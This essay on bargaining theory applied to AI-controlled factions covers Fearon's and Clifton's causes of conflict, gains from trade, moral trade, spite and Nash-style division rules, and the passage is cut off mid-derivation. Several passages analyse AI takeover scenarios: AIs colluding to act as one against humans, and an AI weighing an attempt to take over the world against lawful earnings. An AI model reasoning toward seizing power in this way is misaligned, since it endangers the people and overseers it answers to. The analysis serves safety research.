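# Trade and Cooperation between AI-Controlled Factions with Conflicting Values

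## The question and the ideas it needs

Trade and cooperation between AI-controlled factions is a subject on the border of AI safety and bargaining theory. Each faction is a coalition in which AI systems make the decisions, and the factions want different things. The main question is whether they can reach and keep agreements that all of them prefer to fighting. Researchers study this using game theory (the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose), political science on why states go to war, and, more recently, experiments in which AI agents deal with one another.

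In a simple case, two coalitions, A and B, are on either side of a river basin. A wants the land and water for forest, while B wants them for data centres and the power stations that supply them. Neither places any value on the other's use. Either could defeat the other only with heavy losses, and neither can look inside the other's AI systems to see what they intend. They could fight over the basin or divide it.

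Scott Alexander (2018), in *The Hour I First Believed*, described the same situation on a larger scale. One AI wants to turn the universe into paperclips, another wants to turn it into thumbtacks, and they meet. If they fought, either might be destroyed. Both would divert resources from paperclips or thumbtacks to weapons, the winner might end up too weak to resist a third party, and the loser might wreck everything before it was defeated. If both could also predict who would win, the war would be redundant. Alexander suggested that if they agree on odds of 60 to 40, they could instead replace themselves with a joint successor that pursues the two goals in that proportion. The essay appeared on April Fools' Day and ends in theology, but its bargaining problem is serious.

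### What a faction is

An AI-controlled faction is a coalition in which AI systems with common goals make the decisions. It may also include people, companies or a government.

Power may be concentrated in a few factions even if many AIs have different goals. Developers can run one model as millions of copies, and the instructions a copy receives can give it goals of its own. In one tabletop exercise, a role-playing game with players as governments, AI companies and the AIs themselves, the AIs had thousands or millions of separate goals, but the five largest factions held roughly 90% of the world's computing power, money and access to influential people. The copies in one company's data centres, which all ran on nearly the same instructions, made up a fifth of all AIs at the start and at one point a little over half. A participant in the discussion afterwards thought it reasonable to picture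 that world as one to four factions, plus minor AIs that could make trouble without having much power. The game's designers chose its starting conditions, so the figures are not a forecast.

There might also be only one faction. As *The polarity problem* sets out, if the first power-seeking general AI gains power quickly compared with the time before a second one appears, it will probably dominate the world. Bargaining between factions matters only if at least two can help or hurt each other.

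### Terms from game theory

Game theorists represent an agent's preferences with *utility*, a number for each outcome that reflects the agent's own ranking. Suppose A gives 10 to a fully forested basin and 0 to a treeless one. If A has no preference between a half-forested basin and a coin toss between the two, the half-forested basin has utility 5. When results are uncertain, an agent multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability and adds the products to get its *expected utility*. B's utilities are on a separate scale, so adding them to A's is meaningless. A and B have a value conflict when they rank outcomes differently, so that what one wants done with some land is worth little or nothing to the other.

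A *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes at least one side better off and no side worse off. Suppose A also holds a sunny desert where trees will not grow, and B holds a wet valley under permanent cloud, useless for solar power. If they swap, each gets more of what it values without having to adopt the other's view. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* applies the economists' phrase "gains from trade" to such deals between agents with different values who compete for power.

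What a side will accept depends on its *disagreement point*, which is what it gets if there is no agreement. If talks fail, A and B might each fence off the part of the basin they hold and pay for guards, which leaves A with a utility of 3 and B with a utility of 4 on their separate scales. A will refuse any deal it values below 3, and B any deal it values below 4. The bargaining range is the set of settlements that both prefer to their disagreement points, and its width depends on how much they would lose from conflict.

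In a *Nash equilibrium* each side's choice is the best reply to what the other side is doing, so neither gains by changing its choice alone. For example, when cargo drones from A and B meet over the river, A's do best to keep right if B's keep right, and to keep left if B's keep left. Both conventions are equilibria, and nothing in the situation favors one over the other.

An equilibrium can also be bad for everyone in it. The standard example is the *prisoner's dilemma*. Suppose A and B have each promised to keep weapons out of the basin. Each must decide, without seeing what the other does, whether to cooperate by keeping the promise or to defect by arming in secret. The table gives their utilities, with A's first.

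| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A does better by defecting in either case, and so does B. So both defect and get 1 each, although mutual cooperation would have given them 2 each. Both can foresee this, but they will still defect unless they have some way to bind themselves to cooperate.

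### Why would capable agents fight?

Fighting destroys things that the fighters value. A settlement could therefore give each side what it expected to get from fighting, plus part of what the fight would have destroyed. Political scientists who study war have asked why leaders sometimes fight instead of settling. Fearon (1995) argued in *Rationalist explanations for war* that such settlements exist under very broad conditions, and that the usual explanations of war failed to show what keeps leaders from finding one.

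Suppose A and B both think that A has a 60% chance of winning a war for the basin. On average, war would give A 60% of the basin and B 40%, less the damage. They could divide the basin in those shares today and avoid the damage. Fearon needs three assumptions for this result. First, there must be a true probability of victory, on which two rational sides with the same information would agree. Second, neither side can prefer a gamble for everything to a sure share of the same average size. Third, the stakes must be divisible, if necessary through side payments or a lottery.

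The lack of an authority above the two sides explains why A can attack, but not why A would accept the losses of an attack when there is a border that both sides prefer to fighting. Even so, this lack was a standard explanation for war between states, and it is the obvious one to give for AI factions. Fearon did treat each state as a single actor, setting aside leaders who enjoy the benefits of a war while their citizens suffer the losses. That simplification could fail for factions too, for instance if the AI systems that decide on war lose little by it and the people in their coalition lose a great deal.

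Fearon explained the puzzle mainly by hidden information and the inability to make binding promises. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton adapted this explanation to artificial general intelligences (AGIs, AI systems with broad abilities at or above the human level) and arrived at four causes of conflict.

*Private information.* B knows how good its defences are, but A does not. If A demands most of the basin, it gains if B is weak but faces a war if B is strong, and A may rationally take that chance. B cannot prove its strength by announcing it, because a weak B would make the same announcement. Ignorance alone would not cause a war if the sides could tell each other what they know, so Fearon located the cause in whatever prevents them from doing so.

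*Inability to commit.* The prisoner's dilemma is one commitment problem. Another arises when A expects B to become much stronger soon. B would like to promise restraint, but A has no reason to believe the promise, so A attacks while it still can. A third concerns things that the sides cannot split, such as a single dam. They could toss a coin for it, but the loser would then have no reason to give up the dam without a fight. Fearon listed indivisible stakes as a separate and less convincing cause of war. Powell (2006) argued that they are really commitment problems. In the dam example, indivisibility would not cause a fight if the loser could bind itself to the result of the toss. The AI Safety Book's *Conflict* still lists indivisible stakes separately among the factors that could lead AI agents to fight.

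*Miscoordination.* A binds itself to accept no less than 60% of the basin and to punish B if B refuses. At the same moment, B binds itself to accept no less than 60%. Each made a sensible bet on what the other would do, but their demands are incompatible. Many peaceful settlements were available, and both sides could have kept to any of them.

*Some preferences make agents less averse to conflict.* A spiteful agent values another's loss as an end in itself, so the damage a war does to its enemy partly makes up for its own losses. An unforgiving agent would rather punish forever than accept a second-best outcome, and a risk-seeking agent likes the gamble. Clifton thinks an AI would probably still see some downside to conflict. Milder versions of these preferences still shrink the bargaining range and make the other causes of conflict more dangerous. Training could produce these preferences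 by accident. If developers select the agents that score best relative to their opponents, an agent can gain by hurting an opponent even when doing so lowers its own score.

Clifton believes that his taxonomy covers every way in which rational agents can end up with one outcome when they would all prefer another, apart from a few implausible edge cases. His argument is informal, and "rational" here means maximising expected utility. Real AI systems also make mistakes. *CooperBench* (2026) tested coding agents that worked together on software and had no conflict of values. It found that they often failed to pass on key information, keep their promises or anticipate what their partners were doing, even when they had told each other their plans. Stronger models may make fewer mistakes, but anyone who relies on an agreement between AI systems has to allow for incompetence as well as strategy.

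### What greater intelligence might change

Private information and the inability to commit look like problems that technology could solve, since AGIs could use two methods that human governments can't. An AGI could copy itself and let the other side examine the copy to learn which commitments the original has in place. Two AGIs could also build a successor with the goal of carrying out their treaty, as Alexander described.

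Clifton nevertheless gives reasons why AGIs might go on fighting because of hidden information and unreliable promises. Becoming open to inspection may be slow and difficult, and a faction that works on this could fall behind its rivals at the worst moment, while several AIs are gaining power at once. AIs might also be able to start a destructive war well before they can read another AI's workings or design a trustworthy successor. Some obstacles could be permanent. If a vast AI civilisation's willingness to fight depends on details that nobody can summarise, others may be able to learn it only by running simulations that use a lot of resources. Partial progress could even make matters worse, because an agent whose commitments are more credible has more reason to commit itself to threats, and some threats are carried out.

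Even if A and B could make perfectly credible commitments, they could still miscoordinate. A has to choose its demand while unsure what B will demand, and credible commitments only make a clash harder to undo. The two sides could reduce this risk by making their commitments conditional, so that incompatible demands lead to another round of bargaining instead of war. Conflict-prone preferences are a separate problem because they are not a defect of intelligence, and a spiteful agent that becomes more capable gets better at harming others.

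### Optimists and pessimists

Optimists expect AIs to settle their differences more easily than people do. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared two AIs with two corporations. Corporations that trade must pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts. Merging reduces those costs but increases the cost of having managers who may not serve the owners' interests. Dai suggested that merging might be much more attractive for AIs, which could create a third AI to act for both. He later argued, in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, that AIs able to merge in this way would have no reason to use laws to keep the peace among themselves. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) describes the Foresight Institute's book *Gaming the Future* as also very optimistic, predicting that a variety of AIs will reproduce the checks and balances of the US constitution. Forethought's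 *Convergence and Compromise* is more guarded and deals with future humanity as a whole. Its main hope for a very good future is that people who agree only partly about ethics will trade or compromise over the rest.

Peace among AIs may not be good for people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, worries that AGIs with different goals would cooperate well enough to act as one, in which case having many of them would not protect humans.

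Suppose one AI wants a universe of paperclips and another wants a universe of pencils. If the first wants as many paperclips as possible, it should take a certain 60% of the universe over a war that would leave it with less on average. The most pessimistic view is therefore too strong in assuming that only one of them can get its way and that each is a mortal threat to the other. But that view also holds that whoever strikes first gains an advantage and that nobody is there to punish betrayal. This is a genuine commitment problem, and a generous division does not remove it. Clifton is less pessimistic, claiming that even extremely capable AGIs may sometimes fight in ways that leave them worse off.

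Much of the disagreement is about whether reliable inspection and binding promises will arrive before the means of destruction. If they do, the optimists' devices will be ready when factions need them. Otherwise, factions will have to bargain with limited information about each other, much as states do.

### The order of the work

Each cause of conflict corresponds to a task for anyone designing an agreement between factions or judging whether one will hold. The first is to check whether the factions' preferences leave anything to trade, since no procedure helps if one side prefers fighting to every possible deal. If there are gains from trade, the sides need a way to divide them without making incompatible demands. They then have to learn enough about each other to settle on terms, without exposing secrets that an enemy could use. After that, they must secure their promises through outside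 enforcement or, if they can, by inspecting each other's AI systems. Whatever makes a promise believable can also make a threat believable, so the design needs some protection against extortion. The last task is to judge whether the agreement can survive rivalry between the factions and changes in their relative power.

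## Check whether there is anything to trade

An agreement between A and B can leave both better off by sparing them what they would lose by fighting a war, even if both want the same land for incompatible uses. It can also let each side give up things it values little in return for things it values more, which can be worthwhile even if neither side could ever attack the other.

### The avoided cost of fighting

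A would win a war with probability 0.6, and the winner would take the whole basin. The war would harm each side as much as losing a tenth of the basin. If the whole basin counts as 1 and each side's utility from it equals its share, A's expected utility from war is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 and B's is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. A therefore prefers any share above 0.5 to war, and B prefers any share above 0.3, which leaves A with less than 0.7. Both sides prefer any division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 to war.

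In general, if *p* is A's chance of winning and the war would cost A *c* and B *d*, Fearon's bargaining range runs from *p* − *c* to *p* + *d*. Its width is *c* + *d*, the total cost of the war, so a change in the balance of power moves the range without making it wider or narrower. If A's chance of winning rises to 0.8 and the costs stay the same, the range moves to between 0.7 and 0.9. So unequal factions have as much to save by avoiding war as equal ones do, although the weaker side gets less of the basin.

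Fearon measured the costs of war relative to the value of winning, so these costs can shrink as the sides care more about the stakes. Suppose the war's only cost is lost drones, and A and B each come to value the basin ten times as much as before. The same losses are now worth only a hundredth of the basin, and the range of deals both sides prefer to war narrows to between 0.59 and 0.61. The relative cost of damage to the basin would stay the same, because each ruined acre would also be worth ten times as much. A faction with vast ambitions may therefore gain little from a deal unless war would destroy part of what it is fighting for.

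Attitudes to risk also change the range. Suppose each side's utility is the square root of its share, so a quarter of the basin gives half the utility of the whole. A's 60% chance of winning everything is then worth the same to it as a guaranteed 36% of the basin, and B's 40% chance is worth a guaranteed 16%. Both sides therefore prefer any split that gives A between 36% and 84% to war, even if the war itself causes no losses. The Center on Long-Term Risk compares this benefit to insurance. It exists even if only one side is risk-averse, just as a homeowner benefits from buying a policy from a company that can easily bear the loss.

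Some agents might instead prefer to gamble. The same essay describes one that values a happy brain by the square of its size, so an even chance of getting all the matter in reach is worth twice as much to it as half the matter for certain. If A and B both valued land this way, no fixed division of the basin would satisfy both, because at the same odds and costs as before, A would demand at least about 71% and B at least about 55%. They could still draw lots with a 60% chance for A. That would give each side the gamble it prefers without a war, provided the loser honoured the result. Fearon mentions that Mafia families apparently avoided wars by using lotteries to share out construction contracts. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks that agents who prefer to gamble like this are rare.

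Overconfidence can hide settlements that both sides would prefer to fighting. In Fearon's example, two players divide $100, and either can start a war that costs each of them $20. If both know that the odds are even, each expects $30 from fighting, and any split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31 is better for both. If each feels sure of winning, each expects $80, and no split can give both that much. In the basin, A and B would fail to find a settlement even if A put its chance of winning at 70% and B put its own at 50%. These estimates add up to 120%, and the extra 20% cancels out everything they would save by not fighting. The estimates can't both be right, so acceptable settlements still exist, but A and B won't find one until at least one of them revises its estimate.

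### What an exchange adds

Now suppose there are two kinds of resource, nearby and distant. A puts 0.9 of its value on the nearby resources and 0.1 on the distant ones, while B does the reverse. If each holds half of everything, each gets half of 0.9 plus half of 0.1, which is 0.5. If A swaps its distant holdings for B's nearby ones, each gets 0.9. The table compares this with a war that each side has an even chance of winning and that lowers each side's value by 0.1.

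| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| War | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Half of everything each | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Nearby to A, distant to B | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Avoiding the war is worth 0.1 to each side, and the swap is worth another 0.4. The swap also gives a strong side less reason to demand more. If A used its strength to take two thirds of the distant resources as well, its utility would rise only from 0.9 to about 0.97, while B's would fall from 0.9 to 0.3. Where the two sides settle between such extremes depends on how they bargain.

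Value conflict makes this swap possible. Forethought lists several differences that could support similar trades even in a technologically mature civilisation. One group may want rocky planets to live on while another wants to preserve beautiful regions of space. Some groups may care more about our solar system than about distant galaxies, or want resources soon while others are willing to wait. They may also differ over risks that nobody can remove, such as whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy. Trade based on differing forecasts would probably decline, since superintelligent advisers would reduce disagreement about facts.

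In Forethought's most favourable example, most people want a pleasant society of a familiar kind, and a minority are total utilitarians, who want the largest possible sum of wellbeing. If the majority took the Milky Way and the minority took all the other reachable galaxies, each group would get a future close to the best it could imagine. A small group can sometimes do well in such trades, just as a rich collector who wants only Roman coins with Julius Caesar's portrait could buy most of them with a tiny fraction of the world's wealth.

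### Trade between opposed moral views

A faction may care about what happens in the world rather than about what it owns. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) showed that parties can trade over such concerns too. He defined moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In one example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares most about animal suffering, while Paul eats meat but gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty. Paul agrees to become a vegetarian if Victoria gives 1% of her income to the poor. Each makes a small sacrifice and gets much more of what matters to them.

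Two sides that are directly opposed on one issue can still trade if they agree about something else. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. Much of this money would cancel out, so they agree to give all $2,000 to Oxfam, a charity they both like. The deal can still work if each thinks their own campaign uses money twice as well as the other. Each would then value the two donations together at a net $500 to their side, and should still prefer the deal if a dollar to Oxfam is worth more to them than 25 cents to their campaign. Similarly, A and B might each keep a fleet of drones on the river only to offset the other's, and could instead spend the money on flood defences that protect both forests and data centres.

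Sometimes no available action improves on the default for both sides. Ord describes two people who would achieve more by working together, although each would rather work alone than join the other's project. They can still both gain by tossing a coin to choose the project, or by picking one person's project and having that person redirect some donations to a cause the other prefers. States have also used side payments. Fearon points to the American purchases of Louisiana and Alaska, and notes that President McKinley looked into buying Cuba to avoid a war over it.

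Offering money does not always help when factions include people. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that offering to pay people to give up a sacred value, such as control of a holy site, seems to make them less willing to compromise. They are more open to compromise if the other side makes a concession on something it also holds sacred.

The gain from a moral trade depends on what would have happened without it, which even the parties may not know. If Paul was about to give up meat anyway, Victoria's donation does nothing for the animals. Ord calls this a problem of counterfactual trust and thinks it is harder to solve for moral trade than for ordinary trade. A greengrocer would clearly not have given the vegetables away, but an opponent might well have changed course unprompted, especially over a long period. The prospect of payment could also change what people do before any trade. Someone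 indifferent to animals might start eating meat in the hope that a vegetarian will pay him to stop, and a faction could likewise take up an activity its rival hates in the hope of being paid to give it up.

Moral trade remains rare among people. Websites matched American voters who wanted to swap votes between states in 2000 and 2004. In 2012 a site called Repledge was set to cancel out donations to the two main parties and send the money to charity, but it closed before doing so, presumably because of unsettled legal questions. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests other reasons why opposed campaigners seldom cancel their spending. Each side may think it is more effective than the other, or may be giving partly to show its loyalty. AI factions might not have such motives, but given the human record, we can't assume they would make every trade open to them.

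### Compromise and hybrid goods

Some compromises create value by changing how the sides use a resource, as well as who gets it. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a race to build the first AGI between deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in them even if that means losing most wild habitat. Each side has a 50% chance of winning and imposing its values on the future. If losing is worth 0 and winning is worth 100, the race has an expected value of 50 for each side.

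The ecologists may care more about the diversity of species and about large, majestic animals than about the number of termites. The welfarists could then remove the animals that matter least to the ecologists, keep some of every species, and provide robot animals or simulations without suffering. In the essay's illustration, such a plan might give each side 60 for certain. More generally, each side concedes first on the points that matter least to it, so the early concessions help the other side more than they hurt the side that makes them.

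Two sets of values are resource-compatible when the same resources can satisfy both almost fully. In one of Forethought's examples, some people want a future full of bliss and others want one full of wisdom. Each group might find the other's ideal nearly worthless, but together they could create a society whose members are very happy and very wise. Forethought calls something that serves both views this way a hybrid good.

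Suppose A and B can build a hybrid, with B's data centres underground and A's forest on top. The deeper foundations reduce B's computing capacity, and the ventilation shafts take space from A's trees. If each acre then gives A 80% of what a pure forest would and B 70% of what a pure data centre would, the two figures add up to 150%. Splitting the basin into separate plots always gives shares that add up to 100%. A hybrid therefore offers a gain whenever its two percentages add up to more than 100, though A and B may need side payments or a mixture of hybrid and single-use plots to make sure that both benefit.

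A hybrid may be something only one side can make. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines an AI that cares only about staples, which have room for paperclips inside them. This AI gains nothing by adding the paperclips unprompted, but it can offer to add them in return for a larger share of the resources. An AI that wants paperclips may gladly accept.

Factions with similar values may have less room for such deals than factions with very different values. Forethought gives the example of Annie and Bob, who both care about worship but follow different gods, and Claudia, who mostly cares about the environment. No act of worship would satisfy both Annie and Bob, so each probably has more to trade with Claudia than with the other. Two factions running copies of one model with slightly different instructions could have the same problem. If one wants to grow cedars and the other wants to grow pines,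 both need the same soil, water and sunlight.

The effect depends on how little each side values the other's version. Suppose the cedar faction values an acre of pines half as much as an acre of cedars, and the pine faction values cedars half as much as pines. Defeat would then be less of a disaster for either, so both would have less reason to fight. With the same odds and losses from fighting as in the first example, the bargaining range would double from 0.2 to 0.4. A designer therefore has to ask how much each faction values the other's success, because similarity between their goals doesn't determine this.

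### When both sides want everything

Trade is hardest between two factions whose values are linear in the same resource and who wouldn't both be satisfied by any hybrid outcome. Values are linear if doubling the resources doubles the value, however much a faction already has. Suppose A wants as many paperclips as possible, B wants as many staples as possible, and both need the same steel. A's gain from each extra tonne equals B's loss, measured as a fraction of what each would get from all the steel. As the Center on Long-Term Risk notes, an AI of this kind values a guaranteed two thirds of the resources the same as a two-thirds chance of getting all of them. The only gain from an agreement is avoiding the losses from fighting.

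Factions with linear values can still gain from trade. In the earlier example of nearby and distant resources, both sides had linear values and the swap nearly doubled their utilities. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects AIs that want paperclips to need planets for iron and carbon, and AIs that want many flourishing minds to need stars for energy. Forethought is more pessimistic about trade when linear values also give the future full weight. It argues that the most efficient way to serve each view is probably so specific that no compromise could do much better than each side using its own resources separately. Both can be right, because swapping planets for stars requires only that different resources suit different goals. But if advanced technology could turn any matter into whatever an AI wanted, that difference would shrink and the sides would again compete for the same resources.

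There is much more room for a deal when values are easy to satisfy. Suppose B wants a secure refuge and gets everything it wants from 5% of the resources, while A's values are linear in resources. If A has a 60% chance of winning a war, fighting would give B a 40% chance of getting its refuge. A deal could guarantee B the refuge and leave A with 95% of the resources, compared with the average of 60% that A would get from war, before subtracting losses from the fighting.

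The timing of a deal may therefore matter. Forethought observes that people might get most of what they want from a bargain struck now, while their wants still taper off. People usually satisfy those wants first, so once they are very rich, their remaining wants could be linear and much harder to satisfy. If factions develop in the same way, they may find it easier to agree on survival and security early than on the use of distant galaxies later.

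### What spite does

So far, A and B have been indifferent to each other's fate. A spiteful side also counts the other's gain as its own loss. Let each side's utility be its own material payoff minus *s* times the other's, where *s* measures its spite. At *s* = 0 a side is indifferent to the other's gain, and at *s* = 1 it minds that gain as much as it likes an equal gain of its own.

Suppose a settlement gives A a share *x* of the basin. A's utility from it is *x* − *s*(1 − *x*). In a war, A's average material payoff is *p* − *c* and B's is 1 − *p* − *d*, so A's utility from fighting is (*p* − *c*) − *s*(1 − *p* − *d*). Setting the two equal and solving for *x* gives the lowest share that A will accept:

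*p* − (*c* − *sd*)/(1 + *s*)

The term *sd* is A's satisfaction at B's losses, which cancels part of its own cost *c*. The same steps for B give the highest share that B will let A have:

*p* + (*d* − *sc*)/(1 + *s*)

Subtracting the first from the second gives the width of the bargaining range:

(*c* + *d*)(1 − *s*)/(1 + *s*)

With *p* = 0.6 and costs of 0.1 each, the results are as follows.

| Spite (*s*) | Lowest share A accepts | Highest share B allows A | Width of range |
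|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.700 | 0.200 |
| 0.2 | 0.533 | 0.667 | 0.133 |
| 0.5 | 0.567 | 0.633 | 0.067 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0 |

Even mild spite on both sides (*s* = 0.2) removes a third of the range of divisions that both prefer to war, and a small error about the other side's strength could keep them from finding the rest. Above *s* = 1, no division of the basin is better than war for both sides.

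If only A is spiteful, the width is (*c* + *d*)/(1 + *s*), which shrinks as A's spite grows but never reaches zero. At *s* = 1 the range runs from 0.6 to 0.7, so A's spite has removed the settlements that were worst for A. Spite can therefore improve a side's terms when its opponent is not spiteful, which is another reason training might reward it. Clifton also suggests that AIs could pick up conflict-prone preferences by learning from human behaviour without correcting for the biases that lead people into fights they would not endorse.

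Spite also reduces the gains from exchange. The swap of nearby for distant resources raised each side's material payoff from 0.5 to 0.9. With spite on both sides, each values that improvement at 0.4(1 − *s*), which is 0.2 at *s* = 0.5 and nothing at *s* = 1. Factions with no goals in common can still gain a great deal from the swap if neither is spiteful, so a designer has to check separately for differing values and hostile values.

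Hostility in this sense can come from wanting to be ahead of a rival, even without hatred. Forethought mentions people who might want more galaxy-sized works of art than their rivals have. Someone who cares only about being ahead values a rival's loss as much as an equal gain of their own, so *s* = 1. Models of technology races include a similar quantity, called enmity, which measures how much one side minds losing to another.

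Spite may be hard to detect from behaviour. Suppose B asks for a cloudy valley that A has no use for. If A has no spite, it loses nothing by handing the valley over and could accept a token payment, while if A has *s* = 0.5, it would demand at least a third of B's gain. But A might ask for just as much without spite if it were bargaining hard. B may learn more from evidence about how developers trained A's AI systems, including whether the training rewarded beating others, than from the price A asks.

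### Trade and seizure

A weaker faction may hope that its usefulness as a trading partner will protect it. The theory of comparative advantage seems to support this hope, because it shows that a side can gain from trade with a partner that is worse at producing everything. Suppose faction A can make 10 batteries or 10 solar panels a day, while faction B can make 1 battery or 2 panels. For each panel it makes, A gives up one battery, while B gives up only half a battery. If B makes 2 panels and swaps them for 1.5 of A's batteries, B ends up with half a battery more than it could have made. A gets 2 panels for 1.5 batteries, whereas making them itself would have meant giving up 2 batteries.

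This shows that trade is better than isolation for both, but not that it is better than seizure for A. If A could take B's site and run it with its own machines, it might make another 10 batteries a day there, compared with the half battery it saves by trading. B is protected by the chance that A would lose and by the resources A would use up in winning. A will let B keep at most a share equal to B's chance of winning plus the resources A would use up in fighting, measured as a fraction of what A could seize. If B has a 2% chance and a war would use up resources worth 1% of what A could seize, A will let B keep at most 3%, so a peaceful settlement is still possible but close to surrender for B.

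Advocates of compromise with AIs of other values think the protection could be much better than this. An AI that wants paperclips could take a job and buy paperclips with its wages, and an extremely skilled one could earn and buy more. It could try to take over instead, but the attempt could fail, each extra ally would increase the risk of exposure, and the fighting would destroy wealth. Large states usually trade with small ones for their resources instead of invading them. On this view, people and AIs do not need to share goals as long as the law lets both own property and make contracts.

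The argument depends on how much more an AI could get by force. Suppose lawful work would bring it 10^18 paperclips and control of the world would bring 10^22. If the AI values every additional paperclip equally, even a 10% chance of taking over is worth 10^21 paperclips on average, a thousand times what it could earn. This AI would still accept a deal, because it would lose something by fighting, but the deal would have to offer it about a tenth of the world's resources, and its wages would buy only a ten-thousandth. An AI that values each additional paperclip less than the last might accept a much smaller share. Many people would prefer a 99% chance of controlling 1% of the universe to a 10% chance of controlling 90% of it, although the gamble offers about nine times as much on average.

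The European conquest of the Americas gives a reason to doubt that trade will replace force. Sixteenth-century Europeans could acquire large areas of land for small quantities of manufactured goods, yet they often took it by force. Defenders of compromise can reply that the two sides lacked a common language and legal system, while AIs could understand human law and negotiate easily. Easier negotiation would help the sides find a deal, but it would not improve the terms that the weaker side could demand. Those terms would improve only if conquest became more harmful to the stronger side or less likely to succeed, for instance because other powerful factions would punish it.

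One proposed source of such punishment is a shared interest in property rights. As better AIs replace older ones, each generation might refuse to rob the weak for fear that its successors would rob it too. This reasoning works only while AIs expect to lose power to successors with different goals. An AI that could build successors with its own values would not have this fear, so the norm would give it little reason to spare a weaker faction.

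## Agree on how to divide the gains

Even when A and B know that some agreements are better than fighting, they still have to choose one. More land for A means less for B, so each side has a reason to hold out for the settlement it likes best.

Suppose a war would ruin the basin, so both sides get zero without a deal. The whole basin is worth 2 to A and 1 to B, and each side's utility is proportional to its share. If A's utility is *u*_A, B's is *u*_B = 1 − *u*_A/2. An equal split gives A a utility of 1 and B a utility of 1/2, written (1, 1/2). A split of one third for A and two thirds for B gives (2/3, 2/3).

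### Rules for a fair split

John Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, listed four conditions that a reasonable settlement should meet.

- *Efficiency.* No other available deal is better for one side without being worse for the other.
- *Symmetry.* If the two sides' positions are interchangeable, they gain equally.
- *Independence of scale.* Multiplying all of one side's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change which deal the rule picks.
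- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* Removing deals that the rule did not pick doesn't change the one it picks.

Nash proved that only one rule meets all four. It picks the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their disagreement points, *d*_A and *d*_B:

(*u*_A − *d*_A)(*u*_B − *d*_B)

In the basin, the product is *u*_A(1 − *u*_A/2), which is largest when *u*_A = 1, so each side gets half the land. The first three conditions are enough to show this. If we halve all of A's utilities, the whole basin is worth 1 to each side and their positions are interchangeable. Symmetry and efficiency then require equal shares, and independence of scale means that the same division holds for A's original utilities.

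The fourth condition is harder to accept. Suppose a survey finds that trees will grow on only half of the basin, so A gains nothing from a larger share. A's largest possible gain falls from 2 to 1, but Nash's rule still gives it half the land, because the survey ruled out only deals that the rule had not chosen. In 1975, Kalai and Smorodinsky proposed a rule that gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain. Before the survey, this rule also split the land equally. After it, A gets only a third of the basin, which gives each side two thirds of its largest possible gain.

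Under Nash's rule, a side can also lose when a new option appears. Suppose each side's utility is scaled so that having the whole basin to itself is worth 1, and a hybrid of forest and data centres is worth 0.75 to both. Engineers then invent a second hybrid worth 1 to A and 0.7 to B. Nash's rule switches to the new one because 1 × 0.7 is more than 0.75 × 0.75. B ends up worse off, so it would have a reason to block the invention. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would combine the new hybrid with some land for B alone, giving both about 0.77.

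The egalitarian rule gives both sides the same gain in utility, and the utilitarian rule maximises the sum of their utilities. In the original case, the four rules give the following results.

| Rule | Utilities (A, B) | A's share of the basin |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 1, 1/2 | one half |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 1, 1/2 | one half |
| Egalitarian | 2/3, 2/3 | one third |
| Utilitarian | 2, 0 | all of it |

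B would have no reason to sign the utilitarian deal, since it would get no more than from a war.

Power still affects the terms, because the formula includes what each side could get without a deal. In the earlier example, war was worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, measured in shares of the basin. Nash's rule splits the avoided losses equally and gives A 60%, which is also its chance of winning. If A's losses from war were only 0.05 and B's were 0.15, A would get 65%. The Center on Long-Term Risk regards this influence of power as unavoidable, although it fits poorly with the democratic intuition that everyone deserves an equal say. It also advises a small movement that expects to grow not to settle too early for too little, although waiting is risky. Groupon, for example, turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010, and by 2012 the stock market valued it at less than that.

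### The need for a common scale

The egalitarian and utilitarian rules depend on comparing A's utility with B's. If we halve A's utility numbers, the egalitarian rule gives A half the basin instead of a third, even though A's wishes and behaviour haven't changed. Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule give the same division whatever units each side uses. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) explains that people usually defend this property by arguing that different agents' utilities can't be compared.

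People often make such comparisons by imagining themselves in someone else's place or by using money as a rough measure. These methods work because people have similar needs, so they are little help in comparing an AI that wants forest with one that wants computing power. The Center on Long-Term Risk's example of ecologists and animal welfarists sets each side's worst outcome at 0 and its best at 100, but the result depends on what counts as the worst outcome. Suppose A's worst outcome is no deal, while B's is a disaster as far below no deal as winning the basin is above it. No deal is then already worth 50 to B, so B can gain at most 50 while A can gain 100. Equal gains would give B two thirds of the land.

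Refusing to compare has a drawback too. If B needs the basin to survive and A would merely find it convenient, Nash's rule could still give them half each. Each side can therefore defend the rule that favours it in good faith.

### Taking turns to make offers

In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, Ariel Rubinstein (1982) asked what two self-interested sides would agree on if neither cared about fairness. The sides take turns proposing a division. A side that rejects an offer makes the next one, but the delay makes a deal worth less to both. With a discount factor of 0.9, a side values a deal one round from now at 90% of the same deal today.

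Let *x* be the share A keeps when it proposes and *y* the share B keeps when it proposes. A needs to offer B only as much as B would get by waiting for its own turn, so 1 − *x* = δ_B *y*, where δ_B is B's discount factor. By the same reasoning, 1 − *y* = δ_A *x*. Solving the two equations gives

*x* = (1 − δ_B)/(1 − δ_A δ_B)

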